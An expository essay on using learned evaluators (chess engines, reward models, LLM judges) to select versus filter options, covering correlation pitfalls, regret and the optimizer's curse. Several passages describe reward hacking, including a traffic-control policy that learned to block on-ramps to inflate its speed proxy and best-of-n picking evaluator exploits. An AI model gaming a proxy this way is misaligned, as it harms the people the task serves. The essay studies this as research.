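# Learned evaluators as selectors and as filters: why choosing the top-scored option can make decisions worse

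## Two ways to use the same score

A learned evaluator is a function, fitted to data, that gives an option a score meant to track how good it is. Chess programs use evaluators to score moves, and roboticists use them to score candidate movements before a robot arm carries one out. Developers of language models use them to score draft answers, and call them reward models or verifiers. Developers usually test an evaluator by comparing its scores with the verdicts of a slower, stronger judge, and start using it if the two agree closely on average.

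An evaluator's score can be used for selection or for filtering. Selection takes the option with the highest score. Filtering removes options with low scores and uses something other than the score to choose among the rest. An evaluator that agrees closely with the judge can still make decisions worse when used for selection, because one large error is enough if it affects the top-scored option. The same evaluator may be useful as a filter despite that error.

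### The engine, the evaluator and the base policy

Chess is convenient for studying this because Stockfish, a very strong evaluator, is free and open source. *Zugwise* (2026), a study of software that reads handwritten scoresheets, treats Stockfish 19 as the strongest evaluator available. According to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Stockfish searches through possible continuations, evaluates positions with a small neural network or an older hand-written formula, and reports the result in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A value of +0.5 means the player making the move has an advantage of roughly half a pawn.

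A reference engine is a program whose values are used in place of true values, though they are still estimates. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) takes its reference values from Stockfish 16, with 50 milliseconds for each legal move. In the paper's tournament, Stockfish's rating was over 200 points higher when it spent about the same total time on the position as a whole.

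The evaluator approximates the engine's scores with much less computation. Ruoss and colleagues trained neural networks of up to 270 million parameters on about 15 billion Stockfish move values to score moves without searching ahead. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) builds a very simple evaluator from ten yes-or-no features of a position, each with a weight fitted to Stockfish's centipawn scores. In both cases, evaluator error is an option's score minus its true value, measured on the same scale.

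The base policy proposes the options. It might be a language model sampled several times, or a chess network that gives each legal move a probability. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a chess network of this kind, on positions paired with the engine's best move. Such a network can supply its most probable move, or moves drawn at random according to their probabilities.

Correlation is the standard measure of agreement between scores and values. For each option, take how far the score s lies from the average score and how far the value v lies from the average value, divide each by its standard deviation, and multiply the two. The correlation is the average of those products:

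r = E[ ((s − mean of s) / σ_s) × ((v − mean of v) / σ_v) ]

The correlation r runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Calculating r involves averaging over a population of options. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and counts a score as a proxy for true reward only if r is above zero over that population. An option that the base policy hardly ever proposes therefore hardly affects r, however badly the evaluator misjudges it.

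### Selection and three kinds of filter

Selection takes the option with the highest score, argmax s(a). When the options are n independent draws from the base policy, this is called best-of-n. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines best-of-n as returning a candidate with the maximum score and breaking ties at random. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses "selector" more broadly, for any rule, random or not, that picks a candidate without first trying any of them out, which includes the argmax as a special case.

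A filter accepts every option that scores at least a threshold t and rejects the rest. The pass rate, q, is the share of the base policy's options that the filter accepts. Filters differ in who chooses among the accepted options.

- Random choice: draw one of the accepted options, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities.
- Another chooser's ranking: a player or a second program ranks the options by its own lights, and the highest-ranked accepted option is the choice.
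- Veto: the other chooser names one preferred option, and it stands unless its score falls below t.

A veto requires scoring only one option, but it also needs a fallback for when it rejects that option. If the fallback is to go down the chooser's list until something passes, the veto gives the same result as the ranked filter. Under all three rules, an option's score stops mattering once it passes, so an accepted move at +0.3 has the same standing as one at +0.8.

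### Eight moves

Suppose a player has eight legal moves, A to H. The position is invented, and all the numbers are in pawns.

| Move | Engine value | Evaluator score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| C | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| E | −2.0 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| F | −3.0 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| G | −4.0 | −3.9 | +0.1 |
| H | −1.5 | +0.8 | +2.3 |

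The correlation between the two middle columns is 0.89. This figure comes from a single position, whereas published figures usually pool many. Seven of the eight errors are at most a fifth of a pawn. The eighth is on H, a poor move that the evaluator scores highest.

Under selection, the player chooses H and is now a pawn and a half down. Ruoss and colleagues' formula for converting centipawns into winning chances gives the player about 37% after H, compared with 55% after A. *Zugwise* calls a move sound if it loses less than 50 centipawns against the best alternative. A, B and C all pass comfortably, but H loses 210.

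H is about a quarter of a pawn worse than a move picked at random, since the eight engine values average −1.26.

The same scores can also be used as a filter with the threshold at zero. A, B, C and H pass, so q is one half. A random choice among those four is worth −0.03 on average, more than a pawn better than an unfiltered random choice. The mistake, H, still passes the filter because it has the highest score, but the random choice picks it only one time in four, whereas selection picks it every time. Because the filter accepts half the moves, it can at most double the probability of any move.

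A player with some judgement does even better. One who intended B can still play it under a veto, because its score of +0.4 clears the threshold, and gets +0.5. Another, who ranks G first, then C, then A, has G vetoed and plays C for +0.3, which is 4.3 pawns better than G. The veto would not help a player who intended H.

So selection can do harm even at a correlation of 0.89. Researchers who study reward models would call H an exploit, a poor option that scores high because of an evaluator error, although nobody searched for this one. Which option the error falls on matters more here than how large the error is. If the same +2.3 error fell on G instead, and H were scored correctly at −1.5, the correlation would drop slightly, to 0.88. But selection would then play A, the best move, because G's inflated score of −1.7 would still be far below the top score.

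Eight invented numbers cannot show how often real evaluators make the H kind of mistake. There is good evidence that selection can work very well. The largest network built by Ruoss and colleagues chose its chess moves by argmax over its own scores, with no search. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It occasionally blundered tactically, and its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. The researchers suspect that programs may punish such mistakes more severely than humans do, but they also offer other explanations.

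The number of options probably matters too. On the forum LessWrong, TurnTrout argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that picking the top-scored plan from every possible plan is bound to turn up plans that fool the evaluator, and that people avoid this by considering only a handful (at most three in most sittings, by TurnTrout's own account). A commenter replied that picking the best of a restricted set still risks choosing a bad plan that looks good, noting that people regularly fall for scams and cults. TurnTrout granted the risk and asked how large it is. That seems the right question, but the thread contains no measurement that would answer it.

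### Overestimation and harm

H's score was 2.3 pawns too high, and playing it left the player worse off than playing at random. The first problem is overestimation, meaning that the chosen option's score exceeds its true value on average. The second is harm, meaning that the chosen option has lower true value than the choice made without the evaluator. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

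Wahi gives the simplest case of overestimation without harm, an evaluator that adds the same constant to every true value. If it adds two pawns to each engine value in the table, selection still plays A, the best move, but reports +2.6 for a move worth +0.6. An evaluator can also do harm without overestimating the move it picks. If it underrates the three good moves at −1.2, −1.3 and −1.4 and scores H correctly, selection plays D, whose score of −1.1 is slightly too low. A player who intended B then loses a pawn and a half by following the evaluator.

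Experimenters can separate the two by scoring the chosen option twice. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm. A fixed policy proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, a verifier with planted errors picked one, and the researchers then scored that movement with an accurate simulator. In a task with a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the verifier's average score for the chosen movement from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score fell from just above zero to just below it, so the overestimation grew. But the robot rarely completed the task even with 5 candidates (one safe completion in ten attempts, and none with 75), so its performance had little room to get worse. With an accurate verifier, it completed the task every time.

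Harm always needs a comparison, and two are in common use.

The first baseline is a random draw from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to define reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same test. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. A policy trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps, so that the highway ran freely and the cars on the ramps never moved. True reward fell from −2.28 thousand under the base policy to −57.38 thousand. Training can reach behaviour that the base policy would practically never propose, so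 the size of this fall is weak evidence of what would happen under best-of-n, which only chooses from a short list of the base policy's proposals.

The second baseline is the choice that the selector replaces, such as the base policy's first preference. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) uses this baseline for chess openings, comparing replies for Black picked from the results of about 7,000 games with letting Stockfish choose freely. Against a White opponent limited to a rating of 1800, the picked replies scored 3.32 points lower, with a 95% interval from 7.38 lower to 0.74 higher. Because the interval includes zero, the data don't show whether picking the replies helped or hurt.

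The choice of baseline can determine whether choosing H counts as a loss or a gain. H is 0.24 pawns worse than a uniform random draw. It is 2.0 pawns worse for a player who intended B, and 2.5 pawns better for a player who intended G. The random baseline also depends on the base policy. If the policy proposes A, B and C 30% of the time each, and the other five moves 2% each, its draws average +0.19, and selection from the full list is 1.69 pawns worse than that. A competent base policy's first preference will usually be better than a random draw from it, which makes the intended move the harder baseline to beat.

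In Khattar and colleagues' pooled results, which cover 60 task cases and all three kinds of planted error, the robot finished safely in 43.8% of episodes with a single unselected draw and in 47.0% with the top-scored of 75 candidates. An accurate verifier would have raised this to 49.8%. Selection therefore helped on average, but the planted errors removed about half of the possible gain. In some tasks, results got worse as the number of candidates grew. For example, safe handovers of a soda can fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers picked that task because the effect was strong there, and each setting had ten episodes. The comparison is also with five candidates rather than a single draw.

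### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The saying applies to selection because selection makes the evaluator's score a target.

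Goodhart's law does not predict when to expect harm, partly because it covers several mechanisms that do different damage and need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. First, the proxy may be an imperfect correlate of the goal. Second, the search may reach extreme cases where the old relation no longer holds. Third, the proxy and the goal may share a cause without one producing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length, which may go with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. Fourth, someone may game the proxy on purpose.

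A measure can also stop being good without making decisions worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, where the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure approaches zero among the top-scoring options.

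Wahi works out an example small enough to check by hand. A base policy produces five possible outputs with fixed probabilities, and a single draw earns an average true reward of 0.31. The evaluator overrates two rare outputs, which together turn up 4% of the time. Its scores correlate with true reward at 0.93 across the base policy's draws, a higher correlation than in the chess position. Choosing the top-scored of eight draws raises the average true reward to 0.68. Choosing the top-scored of ninety gives 0.30, slightly less than a single draw, and with more draws the average falls towards 0.10.

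## Why agreement across many positions says little about one choice

A correlation pooled over thousands of positions also reflects differences between positions, which were absent from the eight-move example because it used only one. Some positions are winning for the player to move and others are lost, so the values of all the moves rise and fall together from one position to the next. An evaluator whose scores follow those shifts will correlate well with the engine even if it ranks the moves within each position badly. Following those shifts does not help a player choose a move, because all the available moves belong to the same position.

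### Who is winning, and which move is better

To separate the two kinds of agreement, write each move's engine value v as the average value m of the moves in its position, plus the move's own deviation d from that average:

v = m + d

Suppose that m has a variance of 9 across positions and d has a variance of 1 within them, in squared pawns. Suppose also that the evaluator gets every position's average exactly right, and that its own deviations have a variance of 1 and correlate with the true deviations at ρ. The covariance of scores and values is then 9 + ρ, and each has a total variance of 10, so the overall correlation is

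r = (9 + ρ) / 10

An evaluator with no information about which move in a position is better has an overall correlation of 0.90. If its within-position correlation is 0.2, the overall correlation is 0.92. If its within-position correlation is −0.2, meaning it tends to rank moves slightly backwards, the overall correlation is still 0.88.

The player gains by following the evaluator at 0.92 and loses by following the one at 0.88. If scores and values within a position follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, a move that scores z standard deviations above the average is worth, on average, ρz standard deviations more than the average move. Compared with picking a move at random, choosing the top-scored move therefore gains ρ times as much as choosing with a perfect evaluator. With eight moves, the perfect evaluator gains 1.42 pawns on average, the evaluator with ρ = 0.2 gains 0.28, and the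 one with ρ = −0.2 loses 0.28.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines recovery as the selector's gain over a random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best option. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer out of 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the reference scores in the data. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and recovery was 21%. GPT-5's top-scored answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

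Those variance shares imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. (The weight on the within-prompt correlation is the square root of 0.26 × 0.19, or 0.22.) The rest came from GPT-5 giving higher scores on prompts where all the answers were good.

Landesberg then repeated the test on 500 prompts with five language models from 2024 and 2025 as judges.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
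|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, as the bell-curve argument predicts, and the overall correlation is always higher than both. But the overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation gets the order slightly wrong. So the overall correlation can be a decent way to compare evaluators on the same data, even though it overstates how useful each one is for choosing. Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only stand-ins for quality.

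The bell-curve rule also fails when one error is far larger than the rest. In the eight-move position, where the top-scored move is H, recovery is −13% even though the correlation is 0.89.

Pooling inflates agreement more when the situations differ more from one another. Landesberg also tested 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong. Differences between problems made up only 30% of the variance, and the correlation fell from 0.38 overall to 0.30 within problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a similarly modest gap on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A coding agent attempted each of 492 issues at least 22 times, and a language model estimated the probability that each attempt was correct. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance. It was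 0.79 pooled over all issues and 0.75 within a single issue.

The verifier's average score for an issue correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it. Some of the pooled AUC therefore comes from comparing a correct attempt at an easy issue with an incorrect attempt at a hard one, but a selector only chooses among attempts at the same issue. Among those, the verifier still separates correct attempts from incorrect ones fairly well.

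Even so, pooled figures can mislead planners. Iyengar compared one call to a language-model judge with a majority vote of nine on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 64 candidate answers, a forecast based on the judges' average error rates over all questions put the gain from voting at 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and a forecast that used each question's own rates put the gain at 4.6 points.

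### When only good moves are left

A correlation also depends on how widely the options differ. Take an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 pawns and are unrelated to the true values. If σ_v is the standard deviation of the values and σ_e that of the errors, the correlation is

r = σ_v / √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

When the moves' values have a standard deviation of 2 pawns, this gives 0.99. If a competent base policy proposes only good moves, and their values have a standard deviation of 0.1 pawns, it gives 0.32. The evaluator's errors are as large as before, but the moves now differ less in value. Statisticians call this range restriction. With normally distributed errors, the evaluator will almost never misorder two moves that are two pawns apart, but it will prefer the better of two moves a tenth of a pawn apart only about 59% of the time.

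The eight-move position is a more extreme case. Suppose a base policy proposes A, B, C and H equally often and never proposes D, E, F or G, the four bad moves that the evaluator correctly scores as bad. Across the four moves it does propose, the correlation is −0.87, so all of the original agreement came from moves that this policy never proposes.

Landesberg's data show this effect in reverse. Each prompt also had a fifth answer that was deliberately unhelpful. When Landesberg added these answers to the test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the original four apart. Excluding ties, it correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs with one unhelpful answer, but only 67.6% of the pairs of ordinary answers. Testing an evaluator on a mixture of good and terrible options will therefore overstate how well it performs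 in use if the base policy seldom produces terrible ones.

Best-of-n draws its candidates from a single base policy, so they are more alike than answers from several models. Landesberg tested this setup with four answers from one Llama model to each of 24 prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was well below both, at 2.2%. With only 24 prompts, the exact recovery figure means little. A larger test of this kind would be more informative than most existing ones because it matches how developers use best-of-n.

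Low agreement among the remaining options does not always matter. If a base policy proposes only A, B and C, the worst ranking loses the player 0.3 pawns. Low agreement is dangerous when the shortlist is mostly good but still includes a move like H, because the differences among the good moves are too small to make up for one large error.

### The cost of a wrong choice

A decision should be judged by its regret, which is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. Common measures of agreement give weight to other things.

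Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the right order. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, when there are no ties. The eight moves form 28 pairs, and the evaluator gets 24 right, for an accuracy of 86% and a tau of 0.71. All four mistakes involve H, and selection has a regret of 2.1 pawns. An evaluator that scored A highest and ranked the other seven moves in the reverse of their true order would get only 7 of the 28 pairs right, for an accuracy of 25% and a tau of −0.5, but its regret would be zero. Pairwise accuracy gives the same weight to swapping A and B, which differ by 0.1 pawns, as to swapping A and H, which differ by 2.1.

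Average error can hide rare, large mistakes because, like correlation, it weights each move by how often it turns up in the test data. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves. Suppose an evaluator is perfect except that it overrates one move in a hundred, at random, by 2.3 pawns. Its average error is only 0.023 pawns, yet about 26% of positions contain at least one overrated move. Not all of these moves will get the highest score in their position, but the average error doesn't show how many do.

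Regret can be written exactly in terms of errors. If e is an option's error and s its score, then

regret = [e(chosen) − e(best)] − [s(chosen) − s(best)]

Under selection the chosen option has the highest score, so the second bracket is never negative and regret is at most the difference between two errors, however large either is. For H the first bracket is 2.3 − (−0.1) = 2.4 and the second is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the regret is 2.1 pawns. The constant two-pawn shift described earlier causes no regret, although its average error is much larger (2.0 against 0.39).

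Iyengar proves the same bound for a planner that decides how to spend a computing budget, for example how many answers to sample and from which model. The planner predicts each plan's success rate and picks the plan with the highest prediction. On a set of maths problems with a simulated verifier, its worst prediction was off by 11.1 percentage points on average, but the plans it chose were only 0.54 points short of the best available. Iyengar broke down the errors on programming problems and found that most of each error affected all the plans alike, so it cancelled out when the plans were compared. The planner made good decisions despite poor average accuracy, whereas the eight-move position combined small average errors with a bad decision.

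Recalibrating an evaluator can raise its agreement with reference scores without making it better at choosing answers. Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores to fit the reference scores better, using functions that never reverse the order of two answers. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Such rescaling can create ties, but it cannot put a better answer ahead of a worse one that the judge had scored higher.

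### Chess networks and the engine's ranking

Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks play whole games, so their agreement with Stockfish can be compared with their results. The dataset, ChessBench, contains Stockfish's values for about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games, and for the moves in those positions. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to predict three different things.

- Move values: the program plays the top-scored move, as the large network described earlier does.
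- Position values: the network scores the position after each move, and the program plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
- The engine's choice: the program plays the move most likely to be Stockfish's favourite, according to the network. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

The researchers measured agreement in each position separately and averaged the results, so recognising who was winning did not raise a network's agreement score. The table covers small networks of about 9 million parameters. The ratings come from tournaments among the three networks and are relative to behavioural cloning.

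| Network predicts | Plays engine's best move | Kendall's tau | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move values | 63.0% | 0.259 | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Position values | 58.5% | 0.215 | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Engine's choice | 56.7% | 0.116 | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When the training data came from the same number of games, the three networks ranked in the same order on every measure, so agreement within positions was a useful guide to strength. It was a less reliable guide to how much stronger one network was than another. The second and third networks played the move Stockfish rated best almost equally often, but their ratings were 257 points apart. One possible reason is that the third network's mistakes were more serious, which a count of best moves doesn't measure. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the third network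 learned less because its training data left out the values of all the other moves.

Training on move values supplies about 30 times as much data per game. When the researchers gave all three networks the same 40 million data points, the move-value network kept its lead in Kendall's tau but no longer played better than the position-value network. Their ratings were +252 and +264, each ±22 points. Ranking all the legal moves better did not make the network measurably stronger here, presumably because much of the improvement was among moves that neither network would have played.

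These figures also depend on which positions the researchers tested. One of the small networks was rated 2054 against other programs on Lichess, but 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

The networks sometimes failed to win from completely winning positions. They predicted winning chances in 128 bins, each covering about 0.8 percentage points. Any advantage above roughly 13 pawns fell into the top bin, and the researchers counted every forced checkmate as 100%. In a winning position, many moves therefore had almost the same score. In one game the program could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a check that led to mate in five. It had no memory of its previous moves, so on the next turn it might start a different plan. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a forum post about the work, gives the example of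 a king and rook against a lone king, where the program could keep switching between winning lines without ever giving checkmate.

None of these moves reduces the winning chances Stockfish assigns, so regret is zero on every turn, but the game can still end in a draw. Even regret is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it, and here those values were the same for a quick win and a slow one.

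As a workaround, if the network gave its top five moves winning chances above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. In these positions, the network's scores only produced a shortlist. Ruoss and colleagues think unfinished wins may partly explain why their largest network did so much worse against programs than against people, since people tend to resign lost positions and programs play on.

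The forum poster originally doubted that the network was of grandmaster strength, since the people who challenge programs on Lichess may not be typical players. The researchers replied with results, unpublished at the time, in which it had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in fast games and lost only 2 of 365 games against people, and the poster withdrew the objection. Later in 2024, the team behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero published ChessFormer, a network whose architecture was designed for chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, it outperforms their networks at a similar size and with less computation. That makes it a better evaluator, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is in close decisions.

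Language-model judges also have trouble with near-ties. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, the choice is random and worth 0.74 on average. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. That gain did not carry over to choosing among four answers. In a test on 100 prompts with GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 12% when the model compared every pair and 26% with ordinary scores.

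### Reward-model benchmarks and best-of-n

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with known preferences. Several studies have checked whether reward models that do well on benchmarks also give better results under best-of-n. These studies compare reward models with one another, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether the best one improves on the base policy's first preference.

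*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. Across reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result when each model picked its top-scored answer on a range of tasks. Scores on the benchmark's maths questions predicted results in maths and programming especially well. The relationship was weaker for a test of following instructions and a test of factual recall. *Cheems* (2025) tested 26 reward models in Chinese by having each pick the best of 32 answers, partly with human judges. Its own benchmark correlated with the results better than earlier ones did, and benchmarks that relied on GPT's preferences correlated less well. The choice of reference judge therefore seems to matter as well as the choice of test questions.

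*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found much weaker relationships when the aim was to satisfy individual users. It compared how three benchmarks ranked a set of reward models with how the same models ranked under best-of-n. The rank correlation was 0.09 for each of the two existing benchmarks and 0.26 for the new one. All three figures match multiples of 1/35, as they would if the paper compared only six reward models. If it did, 0.26 is hard to distinguish from chance.

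When a reward model is used to train another model rather than to select answers, accuracy can mislead for an additional reason. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's performance, with similar accuracies leading to different outcomes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy gradient, the training method it studies, also requires the scores to be far enough apart. Best-of-n does not have this problem because it picks the top-scored answer regardless of the margin.

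## What taking the maximum does to the evaluator's errors

An option can reach the top of the ranking because it is good, because the evaluator overrates it, or, often, for both reasons. The evaluator therefore tends to overrate the top-scored option, even if its errors average zero.

Taking the maximum can bias the chosen move's score upward even with only two moves. Suppose both are worth 0, and the evaluator independently scores each a pawn too high or a pawn too low with equal probability. The player picks the move with the higher score, or either move if the scores are tied. A quarter of the time both scores are −1, so the chosen move's score is a pawn too low. The rest of the time at least one score is +1, so the chosen move's score is a pawn too high. The error on the chosen move averages 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 pawns, although the error on each move averages zero.

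### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and proved that it is general. They were writing about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each of a client's options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased given the true values, meaning that repeated estimates of the same option, with fresh errors each time, would average out at its true value. A trained network gives a move the same score every time, so for a learned evaluator the average has to be over separate training runs or over many moves of equal value. The errors need not be independent, equally large or normally distributed.

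Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Option c has the highest score, so s(c) ≥ s(b). Option b has the highest value, so v(b) ≥ v(c). Together these give

s(c) − v(c) ≥ s(b) − v(b)

The right-hand side is the error on the best option. The true values alone determine which option is best, so this error averages zero, and the error on the chosen option must average zero or more. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an introduction to Smith and Winkler's argument, the chosen option's error averages exactly zero only if the best option always gets the top score.

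The regret formula from the previous section adds something to this. With unbiased scores, it becomes

average overestimation = average regret + average of [s(c) − s(b)]

Average regret therefore can't exceed average overestimation, but it can be much smaller. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top score averages 0.85. All of that is overestimation, and regret is zero because the options are equally good. The average overestimation is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

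Smith and Winkler also let the three true values differ. The table gives the results for different gaps between neighbouring values, measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between values | Best option chosen | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These overestimation figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). The original paper's figures were too small because of a simulation error. At a gap of 1, for example, it gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. In this example, the overestimation is largest when the gap is small, which is also when the choice matters least.

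Errors that affect all the options equally don't contribute to the curse, because they don't change which option wins and they average to zero if the scores are unbiased. Smith and Winkler expected estimates to share some of their error in practice, which would weaken the curse.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse leads people to overestimate the option they choose but does not necessarily make their choice worse. Someone who must pick one of several options, and has only equally reliable unbiased estimates of their values, has no obvious reason to pick any but the one with the highest estimate.

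### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the chooser believed about the options before seeing any estimates. The result is a posterior mean, the average true value given both the prior and the estimates. If the true values follow a bell curve with mean m and the errors are independent with a bell curve of their own, the posterior mean is

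m + w(s − m), where w = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

The weight w is the square of the correlation between scores and values. When values and errors are equally spread out, w is one half, so a move that scores 1.5 pawns above the average gets an estimate 0.75 pawns above it. If all the options have the same true value, w is zero and every estimate is m.

Correct posterior means remove the overestimation because they average over the true values an option might have, given the scores. An unbiased score is right on average across the scores that an option of a given value might receive, but the chooser knows the scores and not the values. Whenever the same set of scores occurs, the same option has the highest posterior mean, and by definition its true value averages that posterior mean. Since this holds for every possible set of scores, the option with the highest posterior mean is not overestimated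 on average.

If every option has the same prior and equally reliable scores, shrinking changes the estimates but not their order, so the chooser picks the same option but expects less from it. Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimated number of coins. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins. A chooser who expected a box to hold 45 coins, give or take 5, would shrink the 60 to about 49 and take the exact box.

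*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by posterior means is, on average, at least as good as choosing by the raw estimates. Both guarantees depend on having the right prior. Suppose a player chooses among eight moves whose values and errors both have a standard deviation of one pawn. The top score overstates the move's value by 1.01 pawns on average. If the player wrongly believes that the values have a standard deviation of three pawns, w is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the shrunken estimate is still 0.81 pawns too high on average. Another LessWrong commenter objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. This objection is wrong if the prior is correct, but fair if the prior is a guess.

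### What a learned evaluator would need

A learned evaluator can in principle produce posterior means without an explicit prior. When a network is trained to minimise squared error on engine values, its scores tend towards the average engine value of all the moves it cannot distinguish. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the scores would be posterior means for the kind of moves in the training data. Choosing the top-scored move would then cause no overestimation, as long as the candidate moves were of the same kind.

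Developers can test part of this by checking calibration, which means that options with any given score, such as +0.5, are worth that much on average. But calibration across many positions is not enough, for the same reason that correlation across many positions is not. The evaluator from the previous section identified exactly who was winning but ranked moves within a position with a correlation of only 0.2. Multiplying its scores by 0.92 makes them perfectly calibrated over all positions. Yet when it picks the best of eight moves, the rescaled score of that move is still about a pawn too high on average, because deviations from the average within a position needed to be multiplied by 0.2.

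Calibration can also fail on the options that are selected. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine studies that use models both to choose decisions and to estimate how much those decisions improve on existing practice. Of 55 such papers in *Management Science*, all but two estimated the improvement from a model's own predictions. Many offered no justification, and others pointed out that their models were accurate, stable and well calibrated. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which a model has all these properties and the reported improvement is still arbitrarily inflated, because the model's biases are small on past decisions but large on the new ones that the optimisation selects. Estimating the benefit with a second model, trained on separate data, does not solve the problem if both models have the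 same bias.

They also simulated assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. No assignment in the simulation could beat a random one, but the standard method estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were illusory, and the team behind one of the published algorithms has since established gains with a method that doesn't depend on a model's predictions.

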